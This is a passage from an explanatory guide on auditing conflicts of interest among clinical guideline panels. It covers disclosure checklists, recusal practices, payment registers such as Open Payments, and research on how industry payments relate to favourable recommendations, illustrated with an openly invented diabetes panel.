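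The 2025 comparison of old and new guidelines used this modified version, which has ten items and which its developers have not formally validated. It covers only financial conflicts, so in the invented panel it would miss the specialist who led the trial and the methodologist who had argued for class A tablets.

The RIGHT-COI&F checklist, which Xun and colleagues published in 2024, covers conflicts and funding in more detail. Of its 27 items, 18 concern contributors' conflicts and nine concern the guideline's funding. Sixteen of the 27 cover the organisation's general policy, such as which interests members must declare and how they are assessed. The other 11 cover the individual guideline, including members' actual declarations and the money the guideline received.

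The RIGHT-COI&F checklist shows an auditor what information should be available and where to look for it. It does not assess how well the panel handled conflicts, so a guideline could satisfy every item even if most panel members had conflicts, as long as these were fully reported. An auditor could use the checklist to gather the facts, then compare them with the text of the IOM standard.

### Recusal at the American College of Physicians

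Some organisations publish enough detail for outsiders to see how they managed each conflict. The American College of Physicians' *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026) tables cover every meeting of its guidelines committee. They list each person's interests, a grade for each interest, and what the person may do on the topics that interest affects. These entries come from the table for April 28–29, 2026.

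| Interest | Topic | Grade | Discuss | Write | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped run a company-funded study | Obesity, menopause, guideline methods | High | No | No | No |
| Recent publications on osteoporosis screening | Osteoporosis | Moderate | Yes | No | No |
| Recent systematic review on mental health around childbirth | Anxiety | Moderate | Yes | No | No |
| The same kind of review, covering depressive symptoms | Depression | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
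| Household member's grant from a cancer charity | All current topics | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the 14 committee members had at least one interest that the college graded moderate or high, and for four of them the interest was intellectual. Eight members had no conflict on record. The college also grades staff and guests, including a member of its public panel whose relative regularly speaks about the overuse of antidepressants.

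The American College of Physicians (ACP) restricts the role of members with moderate interests because experience with a topic may bias their thinking, according to Healio's *ACP details how it manages conflicts of interest for clinical guidelines* (2019). Low interests include some that ended within the past three years and that the college would have graded high while they were active. A member with a company tie can therefore go from complete recusal to full participation when the tie ends.

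That happened with the study funded by Grail, a company that sells a blood test for cancer. The committee member's role ran from September 10, 2025 to April 15, 2026, and the April table regrades the interest as low starting April 16, which was 12 days before the meeting. The table contains both entries, so an auditor would have to ask the college whether the recusals still applied at the meeting.

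The American College of Physicians learned of this role only on March 26, 2026, so the role doesn't appear in its January table. Even a strict process depends on timely disclosure. An auditor should also use the table closest to the vote, because grades and restrictions change. A staff member who had published on chronic sinus inflammation could not help write the sinusitis guideline in January but could by April, although the grade was low both times.

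The college's rules do not require members to disclose religious, political or ideological views, according to The Hospitalist (2019). Neither 2026 table lists income from clinical practice, which is an interest under the IOM standard.

If the invented panel followed the college's approach, its six members with industry ties would probably have their conflicts graded high and take no part in the discussion or the vote. The two with intellectual interests could speak but not vote. That would leave seven voters, including the three specialists who earn their income from diabetes clinics.

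### Objections to the standards

A conflicted minority can still determine the result. Suppose the invented panel adopts a recommendation if 60% of voters agree, the threshold that the Saudi back-pain panel used when discussion failed. With all 15 members voting, a recommendation needs nine votes. If the six members with industry ties support class A tablets, only three of the other nine need to agree. If those six don't vote, six of the nine must agree.

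Recusal from voting does not stop a member with a conflict from persuading others beforehand. The Institute of Medicine warned that a few people can sway a group, often by taking advantage of small divisions. One response is to give members with conflicts less control over the evidence. For its guidelines on preventing blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians gave methodologists without conflicts final responsibility for summarising the studies and rating their quality. Clinicians with some conflicts could still help write the recommendations.

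Other panels rely on members to discount what a conflicted colleague tells them. The European panel behind *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a guideline on inflammation of the brain, announced relevant conflicts at its meetings but did not stop anyone from voting. Members could not extract data from their own studies or assess the quality of those studies. This rule protects the evidence tables better than the final judgement, in which members weigh benefits against harms.

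Critics also object that disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and that disclosures are often incomplete. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* examined American Academy of Ophthalmology guidelines from 2013 to May 2022. Companies had reported payments to 21 of the 30 chairs and co-chairs, but only six of the 30 had disclosed any financial interest in the guidelines.

Xun and colleagues argue that complete reporting lets readers judge how far conflicts and funding influenced a recommendation. This helps a doctor who reads the disclosures but not a model training on the class A criterion, because the rubric contains the recommendation without the list of who was paid. What the panel's organisers did before publication therefore matters more for a rubric than what they disclosed.

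Strict rules may also exclude the people who know most. The Institute of Medicine acknowledged that leading experts often have conflicts and may know things about a study that its published report leaves out. It said they can advise the panel and review its drafts without becoming members. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical evidence, takes a stricter position. He told Undark, in *Policing Big Pharma’s Influence Over Doctors’ Treatment Guidelines*, that doctors may do research with industry money but someone else should write the guidelines.

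The *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, from a European surgical group, covers achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. Its three co-chairs, one of them a specialist in the disease, must be free of personal, financial and intellectual conflicts. Experts who have made major contributions to the field will advise the panel but not vote. This compromise keeps their knowledge available, although they can still influence the discussion. It is probably harder to arrange for a rare disease, where almost every specialist may have worked on the same few trials.

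Guideline developers have practical complaints too. Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*, asked 25 of them which requirements still hold. Nearly all (96%) endorsed the transparency requirement, but only 64% endorsed each of the clauses on divestment and on excluding people with conflicts. Some doubted whether stricter standards improve guidelines or just make them more expensive. The sample was small, and the respondents work for or advise the organisations that would have to pay for compliance, so the survey is better evidence of what they find difficult than of what protects patients.

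Wang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Correspondence on "Needs Assessment for Updating Institute of Medicine Standards"*, replied that the survey overstated the urgency of an update. They suggested that a requirement be considered for revision when fewer than 80% of respondents think it still holds. Support for the four parts of the conflict standard ranged from 64% to 76%, so all four would qualify. They also recommended drawing on the RIGHT-COI&F checklist, which two of the three had helped to develop. It could improve how organisations report conflicts, but it would not settle whether panel members must sell their shares or give up their votes.

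## Checking a panel's ties to industry

An organisation's conflict policy sets out what panel members should disclose. To find out what companies paid them, an auditor reads the disclosures, looks up each member in a payment register, and compares the payers with the products in the recommendation. Finally, the auditor looks at the income of the society that issued the guideline. Each step misses some ties, so the auditor should record where they looked as well as what they found.

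### Reading the disclosures

Disclosures may appear in the guideline, in a supplementary file or on the organisation's website, and some panels never publish them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covered 290 guidelines that appeared in a US government collection in 2012. Only 51% had a statement about committee members' relationships with companies. The auditor should record a missing statement separately from a statement that a member has no conflicts.

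The period that a disclosure covers also matters. For its 2021 *Standards of Medical Care in Diabetes*, the American Diabetes Association asked authors to declare ties from the previous year only. Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, looked up the authors in Open Payments, the US government database. Of the 25 authors, eight (32%) had received industry payments in 2020, and 12 (48%) at some point from 2018 to 2020. The declarations were mostly accurate for the year they covered, although one author left out a research payment of more than $10,000. An auditor who relied on them would still have missed authors whose last payment came in 2018 or 2019.

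Both percentages are probably too low, because the database then covered payments only to US physicians. Only 15 of the 25 authors were US physicians, so the search could not detect payments to the other ten. Of the 15, 12 (80%) had received a payment within three years.

### Searching Open Payments

US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) reports that the Open Payments database includes every transfer worth more than $10 and held over 15 million records by June 2025. General payments include consulting fees, travel and meals. Research money can go directly to the doctor or to an institution where the doctor leads the study.

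An auditor can copy the method Mooghali, Glick and colleagues (2023) used in *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors*. They took one 2020 guideline from each of 20 US specialty societies, choosing the one with the most authors if a society had several. They confirmed each US physician author's identity by name, specialty and place of practice, and looked up the payments companies had made to that physician in roughly the three years before the guideline's acceptance. They then compared those companies with the ones the author had declared.

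| Declared in the guideline | Found in Open Payments | Authors, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 68 (25.2%) |
| Nothing | Payments | 101 (37.4%) |
| Payments | The same payments | 4 (1.5%) |
| Payments | The same payments and others | 23 (8.5%) |
| Payments | Only some of the declared payments, or none | 14 (5.2%) |
| Payments | Some undeclared payments, with some declared ones missing | 60 (22.2%) |

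Altogether, 199 authors (73.7%) had received industry payments. Of the 22 panel chairs, 18 had received payments, but only seven had declared any. Of the 169 authors who declared nothing, 60% had a payment on record. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* gives a similar figure for US eye-care guidelines, where 81 of the 149 authors who declared nothing (54%) had payments on record. A blank declaration from a US physician is therefore weak evidence that companies paid them nothing.

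A mismatch doesn't prove that an author hid something important. Mooghali and colleagues counted any payment from a drug or device company, even if it was unrelated to the guideline. Meals were the most common kind. Over the three years, 184 authors received food or drink, worth a median of $487, while 129 received other general payments, such as fees or travel. Disclosure looks much better when measured by value, because authors had declared about 76% of the $98.7 million they or their institutions received. An auditor should therefore report the amount and type of each payment, since a simple count gives a meal the same weight as a consulting contract.

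Accuracy also varied between societies. At the American College of Physicians, one of four authors had an inaccurate disclosure, compared with all 10 at the American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons and all 12 at the Society for Vascular Surgery. These numbers are too small to rank the societies, but the variation is a reason to check each panel instead of applying an average.

Open Payments has several gaps. Mooghali and colleagues had to exclude 101 of the 371 listed authors because they worked abroad or were not physicians. The database added nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 2021, but it still usually omits methodologists with PhDs and patient representatives. Payments are also published after a delay. When Shigeta and colleagues did their study in November 2021, the latest payments were from 2020. Mooghali and colleagues left ownership interests out of their totals,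 so shares need a separate search.

### Checking panels outside the United States

Laws in France and Portugal also require companies to disclose payments, but Lexchin notes that industry associations run most other national databases. Many of these let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, companies name the recipient for only an estimated 55% of transfers of value. A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence that a panel member has no industry ties in the United Kingdom than in the United States.

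A national figure can also be low because companies don't report every payment. In Australia, only 4.9% of doctors had a recorded payment between November 2019 and October 2022. That figure excludes payments from companies outside the main industry association. It also excludes doctors who received only food and drink, which companies offered at more than 90% of the events they sponsored.

In Japan, the drug industry's trade association has encouraged its members to publish payments since 2013. Saito, Ozaki and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pharmaceutical Company Payments and Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, used company data to check six cancer guidelines. Only the breast cancer guideline had published disclosures that readers could link to individual authors. For Japan's 2019 hypertension guideline, *Pharmaceutical company payments to authors of the Japanese guidelines* found that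 27 of the 74 authors who should have disclosed a conflict had not. The top 20 of the 198 authors received 48% of the money, so on a panel like this, an auditor learns more from who received the large payments than from the percentage who received anything.

Spain has no central register, which makes the check slower and less certain. *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain* (Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 guidelines published between 2017 and 2023. The researchers gathered payment lists from drug companies' own websites. Some companies kept only the last three years online. Some posted the lists as images, so the researchers had to extract names by hand. The lists identified doctors only by their full names.

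The team found payments to 564 of the 704 authors (80%), with a median of about €7,500 per author. The 80% seems to include authors whose only recorded payments came in the year of publication or later. Some people worked on several guidelines, so the team also analysed 810 "authorships", counting each person once per guideline. In 430 of these, the author had received a payment before publication and had declared too little or nothing. Another 69 had apparently complete declarations, though some of these had no recorded payments. The share of authorships with a recorded earlier payment is therefore between 53% and 62%, well below 80%.

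Martín-Benlloch and colleagues judged only 137 declarations (17%) reliable. In 376 cases (46%), the guideline contained no declaration. Bravo Toledo (2026), a retired family doctor, objected in the letter *No todo lo que reluce son guías de práctica clínica* (roughly, "All that glitters is not a guideline") that many of the documents were not true guidelines. Bravo Toledo singled out the family medicine documents, one of which was a five-page "call to action" on heart disease. People writing such documents may have had no duty to declare anything.

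The objection is fair, but it changes the result very little. Without the 99 authorships from the two family medicine societies, 126 of the remaining 711 declarations (18%) would be reliable. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Los conflictos de interés, bajo la lupa* that experts are calling for Spain to create a central register.

### What rates to expect

The largest summary is *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021), a systematic review of 37 studies with 14,764 guideline authors. Overall, 45% of authors had at least one financial conflict, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 6% to 100%. Cancer, neurology and gastroenterology had the highest rates. In the ten studies of undisclosed payments, 32% of guideline authors had them.

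A rubric may depend on diagnostic manuals as well as treatment guidelines. Criteria about psychiatric diagnosis, for example, may depend on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose revised fifth edition, DSM-5-TR, appeared in 2022. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues (2024) checked its contributors against Open Payments for 2016 to 2019 and found payments to 55 of the 92 US physicians, totalling $14.2 million. The search did not cover the other 76 of the manual's 168 contributors, so the share of all contributors with payments could be anywhere from 33% to 78%. The Hospitalist reports that neither the manual nor any other public source included the contributors' disclosures.

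The table compares these results with those of the other studies of individual authors. In Denmark, *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) used a public list from the national medicines authority.

| Study | Who was checked, and how | Authors with industry ties |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* | 14,764 authors in 37 studies with varied methods | 45% |
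| Mooghali and colleagues | 270 US physicians on 20 guidelines from 2020; declarations and Open Payments, three years | 73.7% |
| Shigeta and colleagues | 25 authors of one 2021 US diabetes guideline, 15 of them searchable; Open Payments, three years | 48% |
| Davis and colleagues | 92 US physicians who worked on DSM-5-TR; Open Payments, four years | 60% |
| Bindslev and colleagues | 254 authors of 45 Danish guidelines from 2010–2012; public list | 53% |
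| Saito and colleagues | 326 authors of six Japanese cancer guidelines; company data | 78.2% |
| *Pharmaceutical company payments to authors of the Japanese guidelines* | 198 authors of one hypertension guideline; company data | 86.4% |
| Martín-Benlloch and colleagues | 704 authors of 60 Spanish guidelines; company websites, including some later payments | 80% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different periods, sources and definitions. But an auditor can roughly expect half or more of the physicians on a typical specialty-society panel to have received some industry money. Such payments are also common outside guideline panels. Lexchin reports that 57% of all eligible US doctors received at least one between 2013 and 2022. A guideline is therefore not unusual just because most of its panel members have some payment on record. The auditor still has to find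 out whether the companies that paid them had a stake in the recommendation.

### Matching payers to products

*Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey of people who wrote guidelines in the 1990s. Of those surveyed, 87% had some relationship with the drug industry, and a smaller share, 59%, had one with a company whose products their guideline considered.

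*Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) collected first-line drug recommendations from Canadian guidelines and the guideline authors' disclosures. According to a summary by Martín-Benlloch and colleagues, 75% of the guidelines had at least one author with a declared conflict, and in 54% of cases the ties were to makers of recommended drugs.

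An auditor starts by listing the companies that sell the recommended product or its alternatives, since a competitor's payment could bias a panel member against the recommendation. The list may need to include more than drug makers. Norris and colleagues mention a Lyme disease guideline whose authors had ties to makers of diagnostic tests and vaccines and to insurers that reviewed disability claims.

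If the auditor looks up one US specialist from the invented international panel that recommended class A tablets for type 2 diabetes, they might find these entries in the register.

| Payer | Payment | Date | Relevance to the class A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a class A tablet | $18,000 for consulting | Eight months before the vote | Direct |
| Maker of a class A tablet | $240,000 to the member's hospital for a trial | One year before the vote | Direct, though the money went to the hospital |
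| Maker of a competing diabetes drug | $6,000 for speaking | Two years before the vote | Direct, but favours the alternative |
| Maker of an asthma inhaler | $45 meal | One month before the vote | None apparent |
| Maker of a class A tablet | $9,000 for speaking | Five months after publication | Uncertain |

A study that counts any payment would record this person once, as an author with industry ties. The auditor should instead list the consulting and the trial as the main concerns, mention the competitor's fee and leave out the meal.

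Research money paid to an institution is easy to misread. It made up 81% of the total value in Mooghali and colleagues' sample, so one large trial can make a panel member look much richer than they are. But the trial may still matter to the member's career, and leaving it out would hide a real tie to the manufacturer. A company may also fund a member's department through a colleague's study, and a search for the member's name would miss that funding.

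Payments after publication can't appear in the guideline's disclosures. Sivesind, Szeto and colleagues (2022) studied such payments in *Pharmaceutical Payments to Authors of Dermatology Guidelines After Publication*. A panel member who receives a later fee may have already been negotiating with the company during the panel's work, or the guideline may only have made the member a more attractive speaker. Without a contract date or an earlier payment from the same company, the auditor should keep a later payment separate from those before the vote.

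### The issuing society's income

*Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined the websites of the 95 organisations behind the 290 guidelines it studied and received survey replies from 65 of them. Sixty of the 95 (63%) took money from drug or device companies. This was visible on the websites of 52 organisations, but only 20 reported it in the survey. Only four of the 290 guidelines (1%) disclosed the organisation's own financial ties.

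Disclosure of direct funding for the guideline project was better, but it does not reveal other ties to industry. About 65% of the guidelines had a statement on direct funding, and 6% acknowledged that a company had paid for the work. Of the 60 organisations that described their conflict procedures, 47 did not allow companies to fund guideline development directly. A society can follow that rule and still take company money for its conferences or general budget, which also pays the staff who support the panel.

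The auditor therefore has to look outside the guideline, starting with the society's sponsorship pages and annual reports. Sixty-four of the 95 organisations invited company funding on their websites. In countries where companies publish their payments to organisations, those lists can help too. *Cross‐Sectional Analysis of Research and Non‐Research Payments From the Medical Device Industry* cites earlier findings that drug companies gave $86.2 million to 15 influential Japanese internal medicine societies from 2017 to 2021.

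These sources often omit details an auditor needs. A sponsor's logo on a website doesn't show how much the company gave, and an annual total may not identify the donors. As with individual members, the auditor should match any named sponsors to the recommended products, and should mark missing details as unknown. The 63% figure is also old. It shows that such funding was common in the early 2010s, but it doesn't replace checking a medical society's current funding.

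### Using language models to check conflicts

Much of this work involves reading lists and comparing names, which a language model could speed up. It could extract company names from disclosure statements, read payment lists that exist only as images, and suggest which register entries belong to a panel member.

There is little evidence yet on how well language models can check a panel's conflicts of interest. One research team planned to have ChatGPT 4 classify conflict declarations in World Health Organization guidelines from 2019 to 2023 as confirmed, potential or no conflict, then compare its classifications with the authors' own declarations. The team announced the plan before it had results, so the announcement includes no error rate.

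The planned comparison would also leave the hardest part untested, because a model could agree perfectly with authors' declarations and still miss every undisclosed payment. In Mooghali and colleagues' study, such a model would have found no payments to the 101 authors who declared nothing but had received money. A better test would use panel members whom two people had already matched to a payment register by hand. It would count missed payments separately from false matches, because a false match could attribute a stranger's consulting fees to a panel member with the same name.

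Until someone publishes such a test, a developer could use a model to find candidate entries and have a person confirm each one against the register. The model should work from retrieved records and give the payer, amount and date for every match. If it reported only "no conflict", the auditor couldn't tell whether it had found a clean record or failed to find the person.

### The dispute over US vaccine advisers

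Public accusations are a poor substitute for these checks. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a newspaper article quoted by the trade publication PharmaVoice, he criticised "weak enforcement" of the conflict rules and wrote that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies, including vaccine makers. At a Senate hearing earlier that year, he had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts.

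*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a *JAMA* study by Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), notes that Kennedy based the 97% on a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Using a disclosure database that the health department itself had created, the researchers calculated the share of members with a reported conflict at each of the committee's 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The share averaged 27.8% in 2000–2007 and 6.2% in 2016–2024. With about 14 voting members at a meeting, 6.2% is fewer than one person on average. Most of the recent conflicts involved research support, while consulting and ownership interests each affected less than 1% of members.

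The committee also had a recusal rule. According to the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, the chair asks members to disclose conflicts at the start of each meeting and before any vote. Members with a conflict must stay out of discussions and votes on the product concerned. They also can't vote on the manufacturer's other products or on directly competing vaccines. Think Global Health found that only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported a potential conflict. She had run vaccine trials and recused herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research.

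Kennedy's side has a reasonable point that this evidence is limited, because the database contains only what members reported, and studies of guideline authors have repeatedly found undisclosed payments. The 6.2% is also an average across meetings, not the share of all members who ever had a conflict. But Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie point out that members may have reported past relationships or interests that the agency did not consider conflicts, which would make the figure too high.

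The claim that most members had received "substantial funding" could be true even if few had a current conflict to report, because a grant that ended years ago might count as funding. To test the claim, an auditor would set a minimum amount and a period, then look up each member in Open Payments and match the payers to vaccines on the committee's agenda. The available disclosures don't support the 97% claim, and a 25-year-old report on one vaccine is not evidence about the members Kennedy dismissed.

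The replacement members need the same check. PharmaVoice reported later in 2025 that the CDC had publicly disclosed only one conflict among them. If a vaccine recommendation predates the dismissals, the auditor should check the old committee instead.

### The 2026 US dietary guidelines

Kennedy also promised to remove people with conflicts of interest from the writing of the federal dietary guidelines, and said that the new panel would have none. The guidelines came out in January 2026 and recommend protein at every meal and high-fat dairy products. In *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines III* (2026), the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle lists the meat and dairy ties that the panel's members had declared, including ties to the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the National Pork Board and the National Dairy Council. The declarations come from the government's scientific report, so the official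 record contradicts Kennedy's promise.

The government says it chose the reviewers through a federal contracting process "based on demonstrated expertise", and it did publish their ties. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which has filed a complaint asking the government to withdraw the guidelines, argues that disclosure at the end came too late for outsiders to check the panel's balance. The committee supports plant-based diets, which is a reason to verify its claims but doesn't change the ties the reviewers declared.

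Nestle also argues that Kennedy and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, had decided the panel's conclusions in advance. If so, the reviewers' industry ties may have had little effect on the result, and an auditor should look more closely at who chose the panel and who wrote the final recommendations.

Open Payments would have been little help here, because it covers drug and device makers. A reviewer could have a large grant from a beef or dairy group and no entry in the database. For a criterion about diet, the auditor has to rely on the panel's declarations, the funding statements in members' research papers and the food groups' own records.

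## How far industry ties move recommendations

A payment register can show that a panel member took money from a drug's maker, but not what the panel would have recommended without that member. Researchers therefore check whether guidelines by authors with industry ties favour drugs more often than guidelines by authors without them, and whether doctors who accept payments prescribe differently from doctors who don't.

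### The 2020 Cochrane review

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) is the main review of studies comparing how often documents with and without conflicts of interest favour a drug or device. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, published a longer version. The team searched for all such studies up to February 2020 and found 21. Eleven of the research teams behind those studies supplied unpublished data.

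Only eight of the studies covered clinical guidelines. The others covered narrative reviews (summaries of research without a systematic search), opinion pieces such as editorials, and reports by advisory committees, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on approving drugs.

The team reported each result as a risk ratio, which is the favourable share of conflicted documents divided by the favourable share of unconflicted ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.26 means conflicted documents were favourable 26% more often. The table gives the results for financial conflicts.

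| Document type | Documents pooled | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) | 8.3 |
| All four types | – | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) | 7.1 |

The number needed to read is how many documents with conflicts of interest someone would have to read, instead of documents without them, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

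The guideline data alone are compatible with no effect, because the confidence interval runs from 7% fewer favourable recommendations to 69% more. The interval for all four document types together excludes no effect. However, the team had not planned this combined analysis, and most of its extra precision comes from committee reports and narrative reviews. The combined result supports the guideline estimate only if conflicts of interest affect all four types in much the same way.

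The pooled estimate could not include four of the eight guideline studies, but their results were in the same direction. Two of the four each compared one guideline that had financial conflicts with one that had none, and in both studies only the conflicted guideline was favourable. One of these pairs covered efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. A single pair is weak evidence, although comparing advice on the same drug for the same disease rules out some other explanations.

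Nejstgaard and colleagues concluded that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations. They were less sure about other kinds of conflict, for which they had only one small study, on radiologists and breast screening. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises patients and doctors to use guidelines by authors without financial conflicts where possible, and to read others cautiously.

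Lima and colleagues interpret the same figures more cautiously, noting that the confidence interval for guidelines includes the possibility that conflicts make favourable recommendations less likely. The two readings are compatible because an association can be probable while its size and cause remain uncertain.

Later research has barely narrowed the range. Studies such as *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan* (Murayama and Senoo, 2024) count payments to guideline authors. These counts help auditors find conflicts, but they can't show whether the recommendations would have been different without the payments.

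### What a ratio of 1.26 would mean

Suppose that conflicts of interest caused the whole difference. For every 100 favourable recommendations from unconflicted panels, the same number of conflicted panels would produce 126. The extra 26 are about 21% of the 126, so roughly one in five favourable recommendations from conflicted panels would not otherwise have been favourable. The general formula is:

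share due to conflicts = 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

A number needed to read of 9.1 means that about 11 more of every 100 guidelines were favourable among conflicted guidelines than among unconflicted ones. With a ratio of 1.26, this implies that about 42 of every 100 unconflicted guidelines were favourable, compared with 53 of every 100 conflicted ones. The next table keeps the 42 fixed and varies the ratio.

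| Risk ratio | Favourable per 100 conflicted guidelines | Share due to conflicts, if wholly causal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (low end, guidelines alone) | 39 | −8% |
| 1.09 (low end, all documents) | 46 | 8% |
| 1.26 (central estimate) | 53 | 21% |
| 1.44 (high end, all documents) | 60 | 31% |
| 1.69 (high end, guidelines alone) | 71 | 41% |

The negative share in the top row means that conflicts would have reduced the number of favourable recommendations from 42 to 39. This could happen if, for example, panel members with ties to a competitor argued against the drug. At the other end of the range, two in five favourable recommendations would not have been made without the conflicts.

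Panel members' interests can matter more where the evidence is weak, so an auditor can't treat the 21% as the chance that a particular recommendation is biased. The 21% is also a net effect, so more recommendations than that could have changed if some conflicts pushed panels towards a drug and others pushed them away from it.

The ratio also leaves out changes in how strongly a panel favours a drug, which matter for rubrics. Nejstgaard and colleagues sorted recommendations into favourable ones and all others. If a panel promoted a drug from "an option" to "the first choice", both recommendations could count as favourable. In the invented diabetes rubric, the six points depend on class A tablets being the first choice, so the 21% may be of little use in judging how industry ties affect that criterion.

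### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

Fifteen of the 21 studies dealt poorly with confounding, meaning the documents they compared differed in ways other than conflicts of interest. Some compared advice on different cancer drugs, and others compared advice on diabetes drugs for adults with advice for children or pregnant women. Confounding could exaggerate the apparent effect of conflicts. A company with a good new drug has reason to hire the leading specialists in that disease, so payments and favourable advice could occur together even if the payments didn't influence the advice.

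Undisclosed payments would have the opposite effect, making the two groups look more alike than they were. Eleven of the studies relied only on what the documents disclosed, so an author with a hidden payment would count as unconflicted.

The comparison also misses any influence that reaches both groups. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite an earlier review in which industry-funded studies, mostly trials, had favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies. Panels with and without industry ties read the same trials and could take on the same slant from them.

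Using GRADE, the team rated the certainty of their own results as low or very low, depending on the document type and GRADE version. They doubted that GRADE suits this kind of research, because nobody can assign conflicts of interest at random. Even so, imprecision and confounding are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure.

Conflicts of interest may affect how people interpret evidence more than the numbers they extract from it. A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews with and without financial conflicts. Those with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11), but the Cochrane review found no evidence that their results differed. Only two studies had compared the results, so a difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, an auditor who finds a sound evidence table in a guideline should also check whether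 the recommendation follows from it.

Nejstgaard and colleagues also compared documents where at least half the authors had financial conflicts with documents where fewer did. They found no difference in effect, but the data were too sparse to rule one out. The review therefore provides no clear evidence for or against the IOM standard that conflicted members should be a minority. None of the studies had usable data on whether a conflicted chair has more influence than an ordinary member.

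The most precise result comes from 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, where members with financial conflicts voted to approve a drug or device 14% more often than other members (interval 7% to 21%). If half of unconflicted members would vote for a drug, this ratio implies that 57% of conflicted members would. On the invented diabetes panel, the six members with industry ties would together cast 0.4 more approval votes on average, which could change the outcome only if the vote were close. The calculation leaves out anything the six said to persuade the other nine, and voting on approval is a different task from writing a guideline.

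The FDA tightened its rules on committee members' conflicts in 2008. A study limited to committee reports from that year onwards found a weaker association than the other three in the pooled analysis. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that the stricter rules might explain this, although the later committees also considered different products.

### Diabetes guidelines, drug by drug

Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, tested more directly whether guidelines were more likely to recommend a drug when more of their authors, or the chair, had ties to the drug's maker. They took 13 guidelines on blood sugar in type 2 diabetes from a US government collection. Two researchers listed the drugs each guideline recommended, without knowing which organisation had produced it or what its authors had disclosed.

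Researchers found no significant relationship between industry ties and guideline recommendations. The American Diabetes Association's guideline had 16 authors, 15 of whom declared a financial interest. A guideline from the state of Wisconsin had five authors, none of whom declared one. Both guidelines recommended patented drugs from 11 manufacturers.

The study had little chance of finding an effect. It counted a drug as recommended if the guideline listed it as suitable for any group of patients, even with severe restrictions, so most drugs counted as recommended in most guidelines. A guideline that put class A tablets first and one that kept them as a last resort would both have counted as recommending them.

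Many guideline authors also had ties to several competing companies. Norris and colleagues suggest that such ties might favour drug treatment in general over changes in diet and exercise, an effect their analysis could not detect. The analysis covered only 13 guidelines and relied on guideline authors' own disclosures.

US guidelines had five times the odds of other guidelines of recommending any given drug (interval 1.8 to 14), and each additional author was associated with 16% lower odds. The link with panel size fits the IOM's preference for broad panels, but the sample was small, so the link could reflect other differences between the organisations.

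The 2020 review's pooled ratio of 1.26 probably already includes the diabetes result. One of the four guideline studies in that estimate covered 13 guidelines with recommendations on 24 drugs each, which matches the study by Norris and colleagues. An auditor therefore shouldn't count the two as separate evidence.

### Payments and prescribing

Evidence that payments influence individual doctors is stronger. Cochrane's *Pharmaceutical company marketing negatively influences prescribing* summarises a review of 93 studies published on October 9, 2026. Doctors who accepted gifts and payments wrote more prescriptions, chose less appropriate drugs and probably cost health systems more. Doctors who received more meals from a company prescribed more of its drug. This pattern appeared for blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and opioids, among others.

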